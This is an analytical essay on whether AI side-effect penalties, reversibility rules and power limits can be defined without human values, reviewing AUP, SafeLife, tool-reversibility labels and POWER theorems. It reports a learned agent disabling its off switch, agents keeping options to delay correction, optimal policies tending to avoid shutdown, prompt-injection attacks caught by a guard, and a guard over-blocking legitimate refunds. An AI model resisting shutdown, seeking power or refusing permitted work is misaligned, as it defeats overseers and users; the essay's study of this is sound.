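Suppose three auxiliary goals in the six-square room each assign random scores between 0 and 1 to all 11 states. The robot has plenty of time, so for each goal, only the highest-scoring state it can reach and stay in matters.

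| Auxiliary goal | Best score after waiting | Best score after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Dividing the total change of 0.4 by the scale of 2.5 gives a scaled penalty of 0.16. With *λ* = 0.5, the direct path's score falls from 0.98 to 0.90, so the robot again goes around, which scores 0.96.

Under goal 2, a state with a broken vase happened to have the highest score, so breaking the vase made no difference. Breaking the vase makes a difference under a random goal only if the goal's highest score falls on one of the five states with a whole vase, which happens 45% of the time. But with five random goals, the chance that it makes a difference under at least one is about 95%.

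Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with a side effect that the robot's reward didn't mention. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in the grid with a crate and a corner. They argue that if the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

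| What the robot should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person walking back and forth | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disable its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

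Relative reachability failed with the vase because the version in this comparison used the inaction baseline. It failed with the off switch because it penalizes only losses in what the robot can do, and disabling the switch is a gain for a robot that is about to be turned off. AUP penalizes both gains and losses. But the AUP robot that passed all five tests could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid. An AUP robot that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled the switch.

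### One uninformative goal in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test using automatically generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. Agents trained on these levels did their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on SafeLife levels. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for creating gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that earn no points. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

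These levels have billions of states, too many to give each a random score and learn from those scores. The agent therefore first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. Nothing in the network's training indicated that green patterns mattered. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal before training on its real task with the penalty.

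AUP caused fewer side effects than the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It caused 28% as many on the easiest task of creating gray cells, 63% as many on a version with more green cells, 39% as many on a version in which yellow cells kept appearing at random, and about three quarters as many on the task of removing red cells. It also earned 11% more points on the task with yellow cells, but fewer on the version with more green cells. When the researchers replaced the network's number with a random projection of the screen, side effects fell by 48% on the task with yellow cells but only slightly on the other three.

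This is the best evidence that a safety property can be specified without human values. The agent had no human model and no list of protected features, and its single auxiliary goal was not something anyone wanted. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so measuring the effect on almost any goal will detect the damage. The weak results of the random projection indicate that the goal did need some connection to the structure of the world, though not to people.

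A simpler rule, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more side effects than AUP on the removal task and on the version with extra green cells. But the agent earned fewer points under this rule, and on the task with yellow cells it usually earned none. AUP had the advantage of letting the agent push a crate aside and put it back later with little penalty.

It is still unclear why AUP works. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also tested the agents mostly on the levels used in training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though AUP still caused fewer than the algorithm without a penalty.

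### What has happened since

Schimpf and Fluri compared relative reachability and AUP with a later method, future tasks, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. Future tasks rewards a robot for keeping possible later tasks as achievable as if it had done nothing from the start. They object that all three methods must learn for a while before they protect anything. A household robot that learned as the SafeLife agent did would spend its first 100,000 steps wandering at random among Alice's things. It could learn in a simulator instead, but it might not learn about her house there.

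They also object that the methods assume a fully observed world and a reliable forecast of what would happen if the robot did nothing. The forecast is least reliable for future tasks, because it has to start from the moment the robot was switched on. They think AUP may be less limited than the other methods, because it should work wherever a system can learn how well it could pursue a goal.

Osogami (2025) makes a similar criticism in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. He says impact measures offer a clear idea of how to keep an agent safe, but their use remains limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require observable states and nobody can fully observe the open-ended surroundings in which advanced agents operate. He would rather limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, since the agent's own actions are easy to observe.

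That criticism seems right about what researchers have demonstrated, but it doesn't show that the approach can't be extended. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), for example, keeps the form of AUP's penalty for language-model agents but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models that check an action for safety. This makes the penalty practical in a world too large to enumerate, but it is no longer neutral about values if the overseers score what people care about.

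### If the robot learns its true goal later

AUP began as a plausible idea with encouraging tests. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) identified a problem that a penalty for lost options would solve. It is a version of the assistance game in which the robot starts with a probability distribution *D* over reward functions. At each step, the person reveals the true reward function with probability *p*, and until then the robot learns nothing about it.

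Write *R̄(s)* for the reward of state *s* averaged over all the goals in *D*. Write *V̄(s)* for the average, over the same goals, of the most the robot could earn from *s* onward once it knew which goal was the true one. The robot is still ignorant at step *i* with probability *(1 − p)ⁱ*, and in that case it can expect *R̄(sᵢ)*. It finds out at exactly step *i* with probability *(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ p*, and from then on it can expect *V̄(sᵢ)*. With a discount factor *γ* per step, and leaving out a constant for the starting state, its expected total is

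*Σ γⁱ [(1 − p)ⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ p V̄(sᵢ)]*.

Taking out the common factor *(1 − p)ⁱ* gives

*Σ [(1 − p)γ]ⁱ [R̄(sᵢ) + (p / (1 − p)) · V̄(sᵢ)]*.

Until it learns its goal, the robot does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its ability to achieve many goals later, which is closely related to the formal quantity POWER. Subtracting what the robot could have achieved under some default course of action from this ability doesn't change which behavior is best, but it turns the ability term into a penalty for lost options with weight *p/(1 − p)*.

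If the robot has an even chance of learning its goal at each step, the weight is 1. At a 10% chance it is 0.11, and at 1% it is 0.01. Turner and colleagues write that the weight goes to infinity as *p* approaches 0, and conclude that a robot should be more conservative the later it expects correction. This is the wrong way around, because *p/(1 − p)* goes to 0. It also conflicts with their own remark that a robot whose correction recedes into the infinite future can do no better than maximize *R̄*. (A small weight can still matter, since *V̄* adds up rewards over a long future.)

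The corrected version weakens the argument for caution, because the robot's reason to keep its options open is strong when it expects people to correct it soon but disappears when it expects no correction. The game also assumes that the robot can't affect when it is corrected. A real robot might be able to delay correction, and Turner and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps its own options open may prevent people from correcting it. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses partly to address that danger, but this penalty doesn't follow from the game, in which more options are always better. The researchers say that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline is still more of an art than a science.

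### What the distribution of goals assumes

It seems that human values would have to enter through the distribution *D*, but in most of the experiments *D* was uniform, with every state's score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A random goal is therefore as likely to score broken vases highly as whole ones. The vase still gets some protection because a robot with a whole vase can serve either goal. This protection comes from the value of keeping a choice open and doesn't require an opinion about which choice is better.

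When the robot can't preserve both options, it needs a judgment about which matters more. Suppose a loaded cart is rolling down a ramp and the robot can steer it only into a flowerpot or a sleeping cat. If each collision makes the same number of states unreachable, a uniform distribution over goals gives no reason to prefer either. Under a distribution drawn from goals that people actually have, hitting the cat would count as worse.

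An experiment by Turner and colleagues also suggests this. They corrected the robot at step 10 in two of the small grids and compared AUP with a robot that had no penalty, using 1,000 random goals. AUP scored higher on 780 goals in the grid with the crate, but on only 493 in the grid where the robot could bump into a person. Its average advantage in the second grid was 1.22 points, compared with 495 points when the true goal explicitly penalized the collision. The researchers don't know why the two grids differ, but avoiding the collision added almost nothing to AUP's average score over random goals.

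They concede that the distribution is hard to specify in practice but regard existing methods as fairly insensitive to it. That is plausible for choices like the vase, where waiting does little harm, but much less so for the cart. For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues had suggested auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to the task. Designers might train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, and then to operate factory equipment, and use those skills as its auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The robot would then be penalized for breaking a vase, making a mess or damaging the equipment. That could work well, but whoever chooses the training tasks is again listing things that matter.

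### How designers describe the world

The penalty for the broken vase was 0.45 because the description of the room had 11 states. If the designers had recorded only the robot's position, all six states would be reachable after the collision, and the penalty would be zero. If they had also recorded which of four ways the vase faced, and the robot could turn it, there would be 20 states with a whole vase and six with a broken one. The penalty for the same collision would then be 20/26, or 0.77.

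Suppose next that the description includes whether there is a permanent ink dot on the underside of Alice's table. This doubles the number of states to 22. Breaking the vase closes off 10 of them, so its penalty is still 0.45. Making the dot closes off 11, for a penalty of 0.50. The dot therefore gets a larger penalty than the broken vase, even though nobody would ever see it. The same problem arises with auxiliary goals that give each state a random score, since half of these goals have their highest score in a state without the dot.

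Krakovna and colleagues mention giving each state a weight, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This would put the dot and the vase in the right order, but it would make the measure depend explicitly on human preferences. Anyone who wants to avoid that must rely on a natural description of the world already giving more states to the things people care about. It may do so to some extent, because people can often move, combine and use useful objects in many ways. But a sleeping cat would still count for no more than the dot if the description included only whether it was alive or dead.

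An action can be harmful even if every state remains reachable afterward. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, notes that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. For example, a robot that reads Alice's diary and puts it back in the drawer leaves all of those options open.

### Good changes that are large

Large changes can also be good. Schimpf and Fluri conclude that none of the three methods they examined distinguishes good large effects from bad ones. They consider this a serious defect because people might want a system to do something drastic, such as protecting them from another AI.

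Suppose a pan catches fire while Alice is out. If the robot does nothing, the house burns down, and the robot loses most of what it could have done later. AUP penalizes gains and losses of options alike, so it penalizes putting out the fire, which preserves options that would otherwise have disappeared. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it permits the rescue. But it also permits the robot to disable its off switch, which preserves options in the same way. Comparing with the starting state may handle both cases correctly, but then the robot will also take the customer's sushi off the belt.

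The fire, the switch and the meal would each leave the robot with fewer options. The robot should prevent the fire but not the other two, because Alice doesn't want her house to burn down, somebody is entitled to switch the robot off, and the sushi belongs to the customer. Counting the robot's options doesn't capture any of these facts.

Supporters of impact measures can answer that the penalty is meant to restrain the robot, not to recognize good changes. People can override that restraint for a particular task by raising the reward for it, as with the omelette. On this view, it is acceptable for the robot to let the house burn down, provided that it never does anything comparable on its own initiative. This position is coherent for a very powerful system whose mistakes could be disastrous, but it is less attractive for a robot that people keep in the house partly to deal with fires.

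### An upper bound on everything people value

Yudkowsky hopes that "impact" is simpler to define than "bad impact". *Safe impact measure*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how the first could serve as an upper bound on the second. An action's total effect is at least as large as its effect on the things people care about, so a system that keeps its total effect small would keep its effect on those things small too. The entry adds that aliens with quite different minds could probably come up with a measure that people would also regard as safe, which suggests that the idea doesn't depend on human values.

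A limit on impact can't single out dangerous actions if harmless ones exceed it too. Arbital calculates that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ meters per second squared, so a count of affected particles gives every action the same enormous score. Adding up how far the particles move doesn't help, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, even a sneeze eventually changes the motion of a great many particles.

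AUP avoids this problem because it measures changes in what the robot can do, which a sneeze barely affects. For the same reason, it isn't an upper bound. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't change how well it can pursue its auxiliary goals. A cleaning robot that pours paint thinner down a drain leading to a river loses no options if it never has anything to do with the river. Designers could add auxiliary goals that concern the river, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

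The alien comparison is persuasive for measures that forbid every large change, but weaker for a measure that allows a robot to cook. A spoonful of salt and a spoonful of poison change Alice's soup about equally, and aliens would have no reason to treat them differently. If their measure includes later consequences, it will count Alice's death from the poison, but it will also count everything she does over the next forty years if she eats the salted soup and lives.

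### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah has argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still allow a system that obeys it to be useful. He thinks research on impact measures has aimed at the first two properties and given too little attention to the third.

The experiments show the conflict on a small scale. In the small grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the robot unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so it never finished its task when *λ* was above 1. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised the penalty far enough. At lower penalties it was useful but still damaged some green patterns.

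Turner and colleagues propose starting with a penalty so strict that the robot does nothing, then relaxing it until the robot becomes effective. This is a sensible precaution, because designers who start with a weak penalty may discover the damage too late. It works if the penalty is larger for harmful plans than for useful ones, so that the useful ones become available first. This is true in the grid with the crate, where wedging the crate closes off more options than pushing it aside.

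A measure that penalizes a robot for making states unreachable can give a harmful change and a harmless one the same penalty. Suppose one robot has to make an omelette and another has to get down a narrow corridor where a sleeping cat blocks the way. Each task gives a reward of 1 point, and the designers' description of the world records whether the egg is whole or broken and whether the cat is alive or dead. If breaking the egg and killing the cat make the same share of states unreachable, they carry the same penalty, so any penalty setting that lets the first robot break the egg also lets the second run over the cat. The designers can prevent this by reducing the reward for the corridor task or giving more weight to states with a living cat, but both fixes require them to know that cats matter more than eggs.

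## Is "do only what can be undone" a value-neutral rule?

A designer who doesn't want to decide how much more a cat matters than an egg could tell both robots to do only what they can undo. The egg would stay whole and the cat would stay alive, although the rule mentions neither. The rule forbids irreversible steps however large the reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a relative reachability penalty.

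Taken literally, the rule forbids everything, because no physical process runs exactly backward. A robot that moves a chair and puts it back has still drained its battery, warmed the air and worn the carpet. Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that because time flows, any loss is in a sense irreversible. *Irreversible Loss* (2022), a philosophy chapter, considers the objection that the notion is therefore empty and offers a more sensible conception. When people say they can undo something, they usually mean they can restore it in the respects that matter.

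### Which differences count

Designers can define reversibility exactly by sorting the possible states of the world into equivalence classes. Two states belong to the same class if they agree in every respect that counts. An action taken in state *s* is reversible if the agent can afterward bring the world into some state in *[s]*, the class that contains *s*.

Reversibility can also come in degrees. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay on an effective altruism website, defines reversibility as the reciprocal of the direct cost of going back. By that definition, breaking a cup that costs $5 to replace is ten times as reversible as breaking one that costs $50.

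The designers' choice of classes determines what the rule forbids. Every action is irreversible if each state has its own class, but even burning the house down counts as reversible if all states share one class.

Suppose a robot knocks Alice's cup off the table. It can buy another cup of the same model, or it can glue the pieces together, which leaves a cup that leaks.

| What has to be the same | Buying the same model | Gluing the pieces |
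|---|---|---|
| Alice can drink coffee from it | Restores it | Doesn't restore it |
| It is the cup her grandmother used | Doesn't restore it | Restores it |
| Every stain and scratch is as before | Doesn't restore it | Doesn't restore it |

The robot could not work out which row to use even from a complete physical description of both cups. *Reversibility*, another essay from the effective altruism community, compares a glass lying on its side with a shattered one and treats either as restored once someone can fill it with water again. That standard is right for a glass in a café but not for an heirloom. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) gives the example of a bucket of water. If people just need some liquid, a robot could replace the water with tinted alcohol and lose nothing that matters, but any change is irreversible if the bucket holds the bath water of somebody's dead husband.

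Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversible loss that help explain why the rows differ. It may mean a loss of flexibility, or the loss of something distinctive or even unique. A new cup restores Alice's flexibility at breakfast, but whether the old cup was unique in a way that matters depends on her and her grandmother.

A cautious designer might use very narrow classes, so that only near-perfect restoration counts. The robot would then refuse to wash the cup, because it couldn't put the coffee stain back. The choice of classes is therefore a value judgment, though often an easy one, as with the café's standard, which few people would object to.

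### Learning what cannot be undone

Early work on reversibility in reinforcement learning let agents learn from experience what they could undo. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent both to do its task and to return to its starting state, so that it could avoid states it couldn't reliably return from. Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) instead trained a model to predict which of two observations tends to come first, without labeled examples. An agent that always sees a whole cup before the shards can infer that breaking the cup is hard to undo. It wouldn't infer this about opening a door, because it sees doors open and closed in either order.

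Neither approach needs a list of valuable objects, but what the agent observes limits what it can learn. An agent that has watched people replace cups may conclude that breaking the grandmother's cup is reversible if the replacement looks the same. It may also learn that bread never turns back into dough, and so avoid baking.

### Who labels an agent's tools

The question has become more practical now that language models use tools, programs that can delete files, send emails or pay bills. Exact restoration is also more realistic in software, because a program can copy a file bit for bit. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. Those marks don't cover how to undo a call or who has the authority to undo it.

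Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that do:

| Class | What the agent can do after the call |
|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed, so there is nothing to undo |
| R1 | Restore the earlier state exactly |
| R2 | Reach an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost |
| R3 | Recover only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Neither recall nor compensate for the effect |

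They drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance and linked the labels to evidence about what each tool does. When an agent proposes a call, a program looks up the tool's label and adjusts it to the details of the call. The program puts unrecognized tools in R4.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a human curator writes down how the effects of each tool in a domain, such as airline bookings, might be reversed. Before a call goes through, the system looks for other calls that would undo it, checks them against the current database and scores the result from 0 to 1. It blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

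In two other projects, the researchers supplied the labels themselves. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. It labels the simulated tools in its benchmark as idempotent (leaving the world unchanged), reversible, compensable or irreversible. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels a tool "pure" if it only computes, "read" if it looks something up, "write" if it makes a correctable change and "destructive" if it makes a change nobody can undo.

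Applying these definitions to three ordinary actions gives different answers.

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | Kovalenko and Redchych |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a backed-up file | R1 if the agent can restore it alone | Reversible if the curator has listed a restore tool | Reversible | Destructive |
| Emailing an outsider | R4 | Irreversible | Compensable | Destructive |
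| Making a refundable payment | R2 if the cost is known and accepted | Compensable | Compensable | Destructive |

### Deleting a backed-up file

The deleted file is the best case for a value-neutral rule. Zhai and colleagues call an action *a* reversible if there is another action *a⁻¹* such that

*exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id*,

which means that doing *a* and then *a⁻¹* leaves the world as it was. A program can check whether the restored file matches the original bit for bit, and nobody has to judge whether Alice cared about it. (Their formula for idempotent actions, that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once, works less well. It also fits deleting a file, which certainly changes something.)

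Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A program can check the first two fairly easily. If Alice's colleague looked for the file while it was missing and told a client that it didn't exist, restoring a perfect copy won't undo what the client was told.

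Even a formal check of whether an action has been undone requires a decision about what to compare. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi undid changes in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. They compared the current version, the files and the markers of an unfinished merge, and ignored certain logs and timestamps. The usual way of undoing a saved change worked in the ordinary case, but when a merge was pending, it restored the files and lost the merge markers. If the researchers had not included those markers in the comparison, the undo would have passed the check.

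Undoing an action can also do damage. In another experiment, an agent edited a file, and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four variants of the test. Merging the versions kept it, but when both edits touched the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. Removing a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but destroyed a row that another user had since added. The undo would have passed a check that only compared the database with its earlier state.

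Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, so "close the tab" can't be put in the same class for every browser.

### Sending an email

Suppose the agent emails Alice's salary details to her landlord. It can delete the message from her sent folder, but the landlord has read it. Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email as destructive for this reason, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. For incidental notices, such as an automatic message that a meeting has moved, they instead classify the call by whether the agent can undo the change that triggered the notice. They admit that reviewers may draw the line between intended and incidental messages in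 different places.

Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Their test is whether the agent can still satisfy the user's new instructions, and often it can. If Alice changes an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, a second email will usually do. But it won't help a guest who relied on the first email and bought a nonrefundable train ticket. An email's effect depends on what it said and what its readers did next, which can't be inferred from the tool's name.

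Designers can avoid judging the content by treating every message to an outsider as irreversible. A program can check that rule, but the rule puts "See you at six" in the same class as the salary details. Waghmare and Sufi also tested a guard against multi-step leaks. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later call that could send the data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would protect Alice's diary from publication, but not from a robot that only reads it.

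### Making a refundable payment

Suppose the agent pays $100 for a hotel room and the hotel refunds only $90 if Alice cancels. Waghmare and Sufi allow such a payment in R2 only if the agent or person acting accepts the remaining difference, and Zhai and colleagues require the result to be "acceptable under the new specification". In both cases, somebody has to decide whether losing $10 is acceptable.

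POLAR turns this decision into a number. A compensable step gets the score

*φ = w · (1 − w_loss)*,

where *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry and *w_loss* is how much the curator thinks is lost. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the payment goes through. If the curator sets the loss at 0.20, perhaps because refunds take a month, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the payment. When undoing an action takes several steps, the lowest score counts.

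The curator sets these weights before the system runs, so POLAR needs no model of Alice. A 10% fee gets the same weight whether she is rich or needs the $10 for food. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if what people can do "is not enough". No refund formula determines whether a remedy is enough.

Zhai and colleagues derive the Irreversibility Cost Principle from their classes. Suppose a user changes her instructions, and the new ones conflict with something the agent has already done. If the action was reversible, the agent can undo it exactly. If it was compensable, there is a cost that no planning can avoid. If it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof just applies the definitions, so the principle can't settle which class an action belongs to. It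 is still useful in practice, because it implies that designers should give tools a way to cancel instead of hoping for a better planner.

### Do the labels help?

People may disagree about the labels even when they have the same description of a tool. Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. He settled on a rating for 148, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Only one of the 31 tools that the draft put in the exact-restoration class stayed there. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests exact restoration is rarer than a list of undo commands would indicate.

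Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of a language-model agent. In 29 of them, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their guard would have paused before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that pauses before any change to data would have done so in 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have paused 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. So in this test, the guard did better because it checked for disclosure, and its finer distinctions about what can be undone didn't reduce the number of interruptions.

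POLAR's results are more discouraging. Kang and colleagues tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points at the airline, but the score of the strongest model at the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, though customers legitimately ask for both.

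It isn't clear that the analysis of reversibility caused even the airline gains. No airline tool exactly undoes another, so when Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses, it blocked nearly every call that would change a booking. This version's average gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. A rule that refused more often might have done as well. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. Small changes to the loss weights made little difference for the one model that Kang and colleagues checked. That is some reassurance about the exact weights, but it doesn't show that the curator's classes were right.

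Zhai and colleagues measured how well an agent adapts when its instructions change. Their method returns to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting over, but it discarded fewer than one completed step per run, compared with about 11. Labeling actions by whether they could be undone saved work, but a language model judged whether an earlier action conflicted with the new instructions, so the running system still relied on an interpretation of what the user wanted.

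Formal checking works best in the work of Kovalenko and Redchych, who built a program that replays an agent's calls and finds every destructive one the user hadn't confirmed. It needs no human judge once the labels exist. A small language model made 94 such calls in 498 office tasks before training, and training removed them. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, trained versions made 24 to 37 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the untrained model. The trained models had apparently learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. When the researchers wrote each tool's effects into its description and varied the names during training, the number fell only from 24 to 19.

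### Reversible harm and irreversible help

Even with accurate labels, the rule would not be a good guide to harm. Suppose a robot locks Alice in her study for an hour and then lets her out. The door, the furniture and Alice are all back where they were, so the episode counts as undone if the designers' description of the world records only positions. If they also included the passing hours of her life, locking her in would be irreversible, but so would keeping her company for an hour. A rule against locking doors would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from locking up at night when she asks.

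A refund can also come too late. If a mistaken payment empties Alice's account on the day her rent is due, she may get every dollar back a week later and still have paid her rent late. Waghmare and Sufi accept that a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or authorization.

The rule also forbids many things people want. Removing an inflamed appendix can't be undone, and neither can sending a dinner invitation. Some actions are meant to be irreversible. If a former customer asks a company to erase her records, an agent that keeps a secret backup follows the rule but doesn't do what she asked.

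Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by letting an agent take an irreversible action if a person explicitly authorizes it, and Kovalenko and Redchych require confirmation for the same purpose. This is a more sensible use of reversibility than a ban. The labels determine when the agent asks, and the person judges whether the action is worth taking. This works only if the person considers each request, and the guard in the recorded runs would have asked roughly three times for every two harmless tasks. Someone who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

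## Can limits on power and resources be defined without human concepts?

People could also limit what a system is *able* to do, which would leave them fewer actions to review. A robot with no money, no network connection and no key to the front door can do limited damage, however badly it misunderstands Alice. Such a limit looks value-neutral because power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats Russell's example that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and adds that it can't make paperclips either. Resources and open options also help with almost any goal. If so, designers might be able to measure and limit power without deciding which goals are good.

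### Resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Its model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state *sᵢ*, and the agent's utility is the sum *U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)*. At each step the agent assigns its resources to regions, and the resources in a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the feasible plan whose final state has the highest utility.

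In this model, a resource is anything that makes actions available, including energy, matter, and techniques for turning one material into another.

The agent is indifferent to a region if *Uᵢ* is the same for every state of that region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that produces new resources and eventually returns any it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent's plan gains nothing from a region to which it is indifferent, and its spare resources are enough for a cheap lunch there, it can add the cheap lunch and do at least as well as before.

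A robot whose only goal is to keep Alice's study warm would be indifferent to her vegetable bed. Covering the bed with solar panels that soon pay for themselves would not set back the robot's goal, and would advance it if the extra electricity helped to heat the study.

Some critics had argued that capable machines would trade with people or leave them alone. In this model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would, and it has a reason to spare a region only if its utility depends on what happens there. The proof is easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, because extra resources in their model can only add to what the agent can do. Real resources can be a burden because someone has to store and guard them. The model still explains why a harmless goal isn't enough to make a machine leave other people's things alone.

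### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the ability to achieve goals directly, instead of the things that provide it. Their formal quantity, POWER, depends on a probability distribution over reward functions:

*POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]*.

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from the distribution, *V(s)* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect under *R* starting from state *s*, and *E* is the average over draws of *R*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

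Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a closet and locks behind the robot. The other leads to a landing, from which the robot can settle permanently in the kitchen, the study or the garden. The closet, kitchen, study and garden each get an independent random score between 0 and 1. There is no discounting (*γ* approaches 1), so only where the robot ends up matters.

In the closet the robot gets whatever the closet scores, which is 0.5 on average. On the landing it can choose the best of three scores. The chance that *n* independent scores all fall below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the highest of them averages

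*∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)*.

The closet therefore has a POWER of 0.5 and the landing 0.75. Entering the closet is the robot's best choice only if the closet has the highest of the four scores, which happens a quarter of the time.

Like the closet, shutdown is a single outcome that leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its scores to different states. In environments with certain symmetries, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of these reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share to at least three quarters in an example with four places where the agent can stay.

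These theorems concern agents that plan perfectly in finite worlds they can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Designers also don't choose reward functions at random. The move that leads to more POWER isn't always best for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, a move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the others.

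POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best plan for every goal. Anyone in a lottery shop *could* pick the winning ticket, so the formula counts them as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest a version that counts only the plans the agent knows. If a robot knows how to reach three of five final outcomes, its POWER is 0.75. Once it learns how to reach the other two, its POWER is 5/6, or about 0.83. To cap this version, designers have to know what the robot knows, and the robot can exceed the cap just by learning.

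### Three outcomes or five

Like the penalty for breaking the vase, a robot's POWER depends on the ontology, the list of things included in the model, so it can rise without any change in the robot or the house. Suppose the designers list the garden's gate, pond and apple tree separately instead of treating the garden as one place. The landing now leads to five outcomes instead of three, so the robot's POWER there rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. With a limit of 0.8, the robot could go onto the landing under the old description but not under the new one.

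The description can even reverse which door gives the robot more POWER. If the designers still count the garden as one place but list the four corners of the closet separately, the closet has a POWER of 0.8 and the landing 0.75, so by this measure the robot gains power by locking itself in the closet.

Describing the world in finer detail raises a robot's POWER only where the robot can choose among the new outcomes, so designers needn't worry about every molecule of air. But a robot in a closet can choose among a great many positions, so describing its position in finer detail would still raise its POWER.

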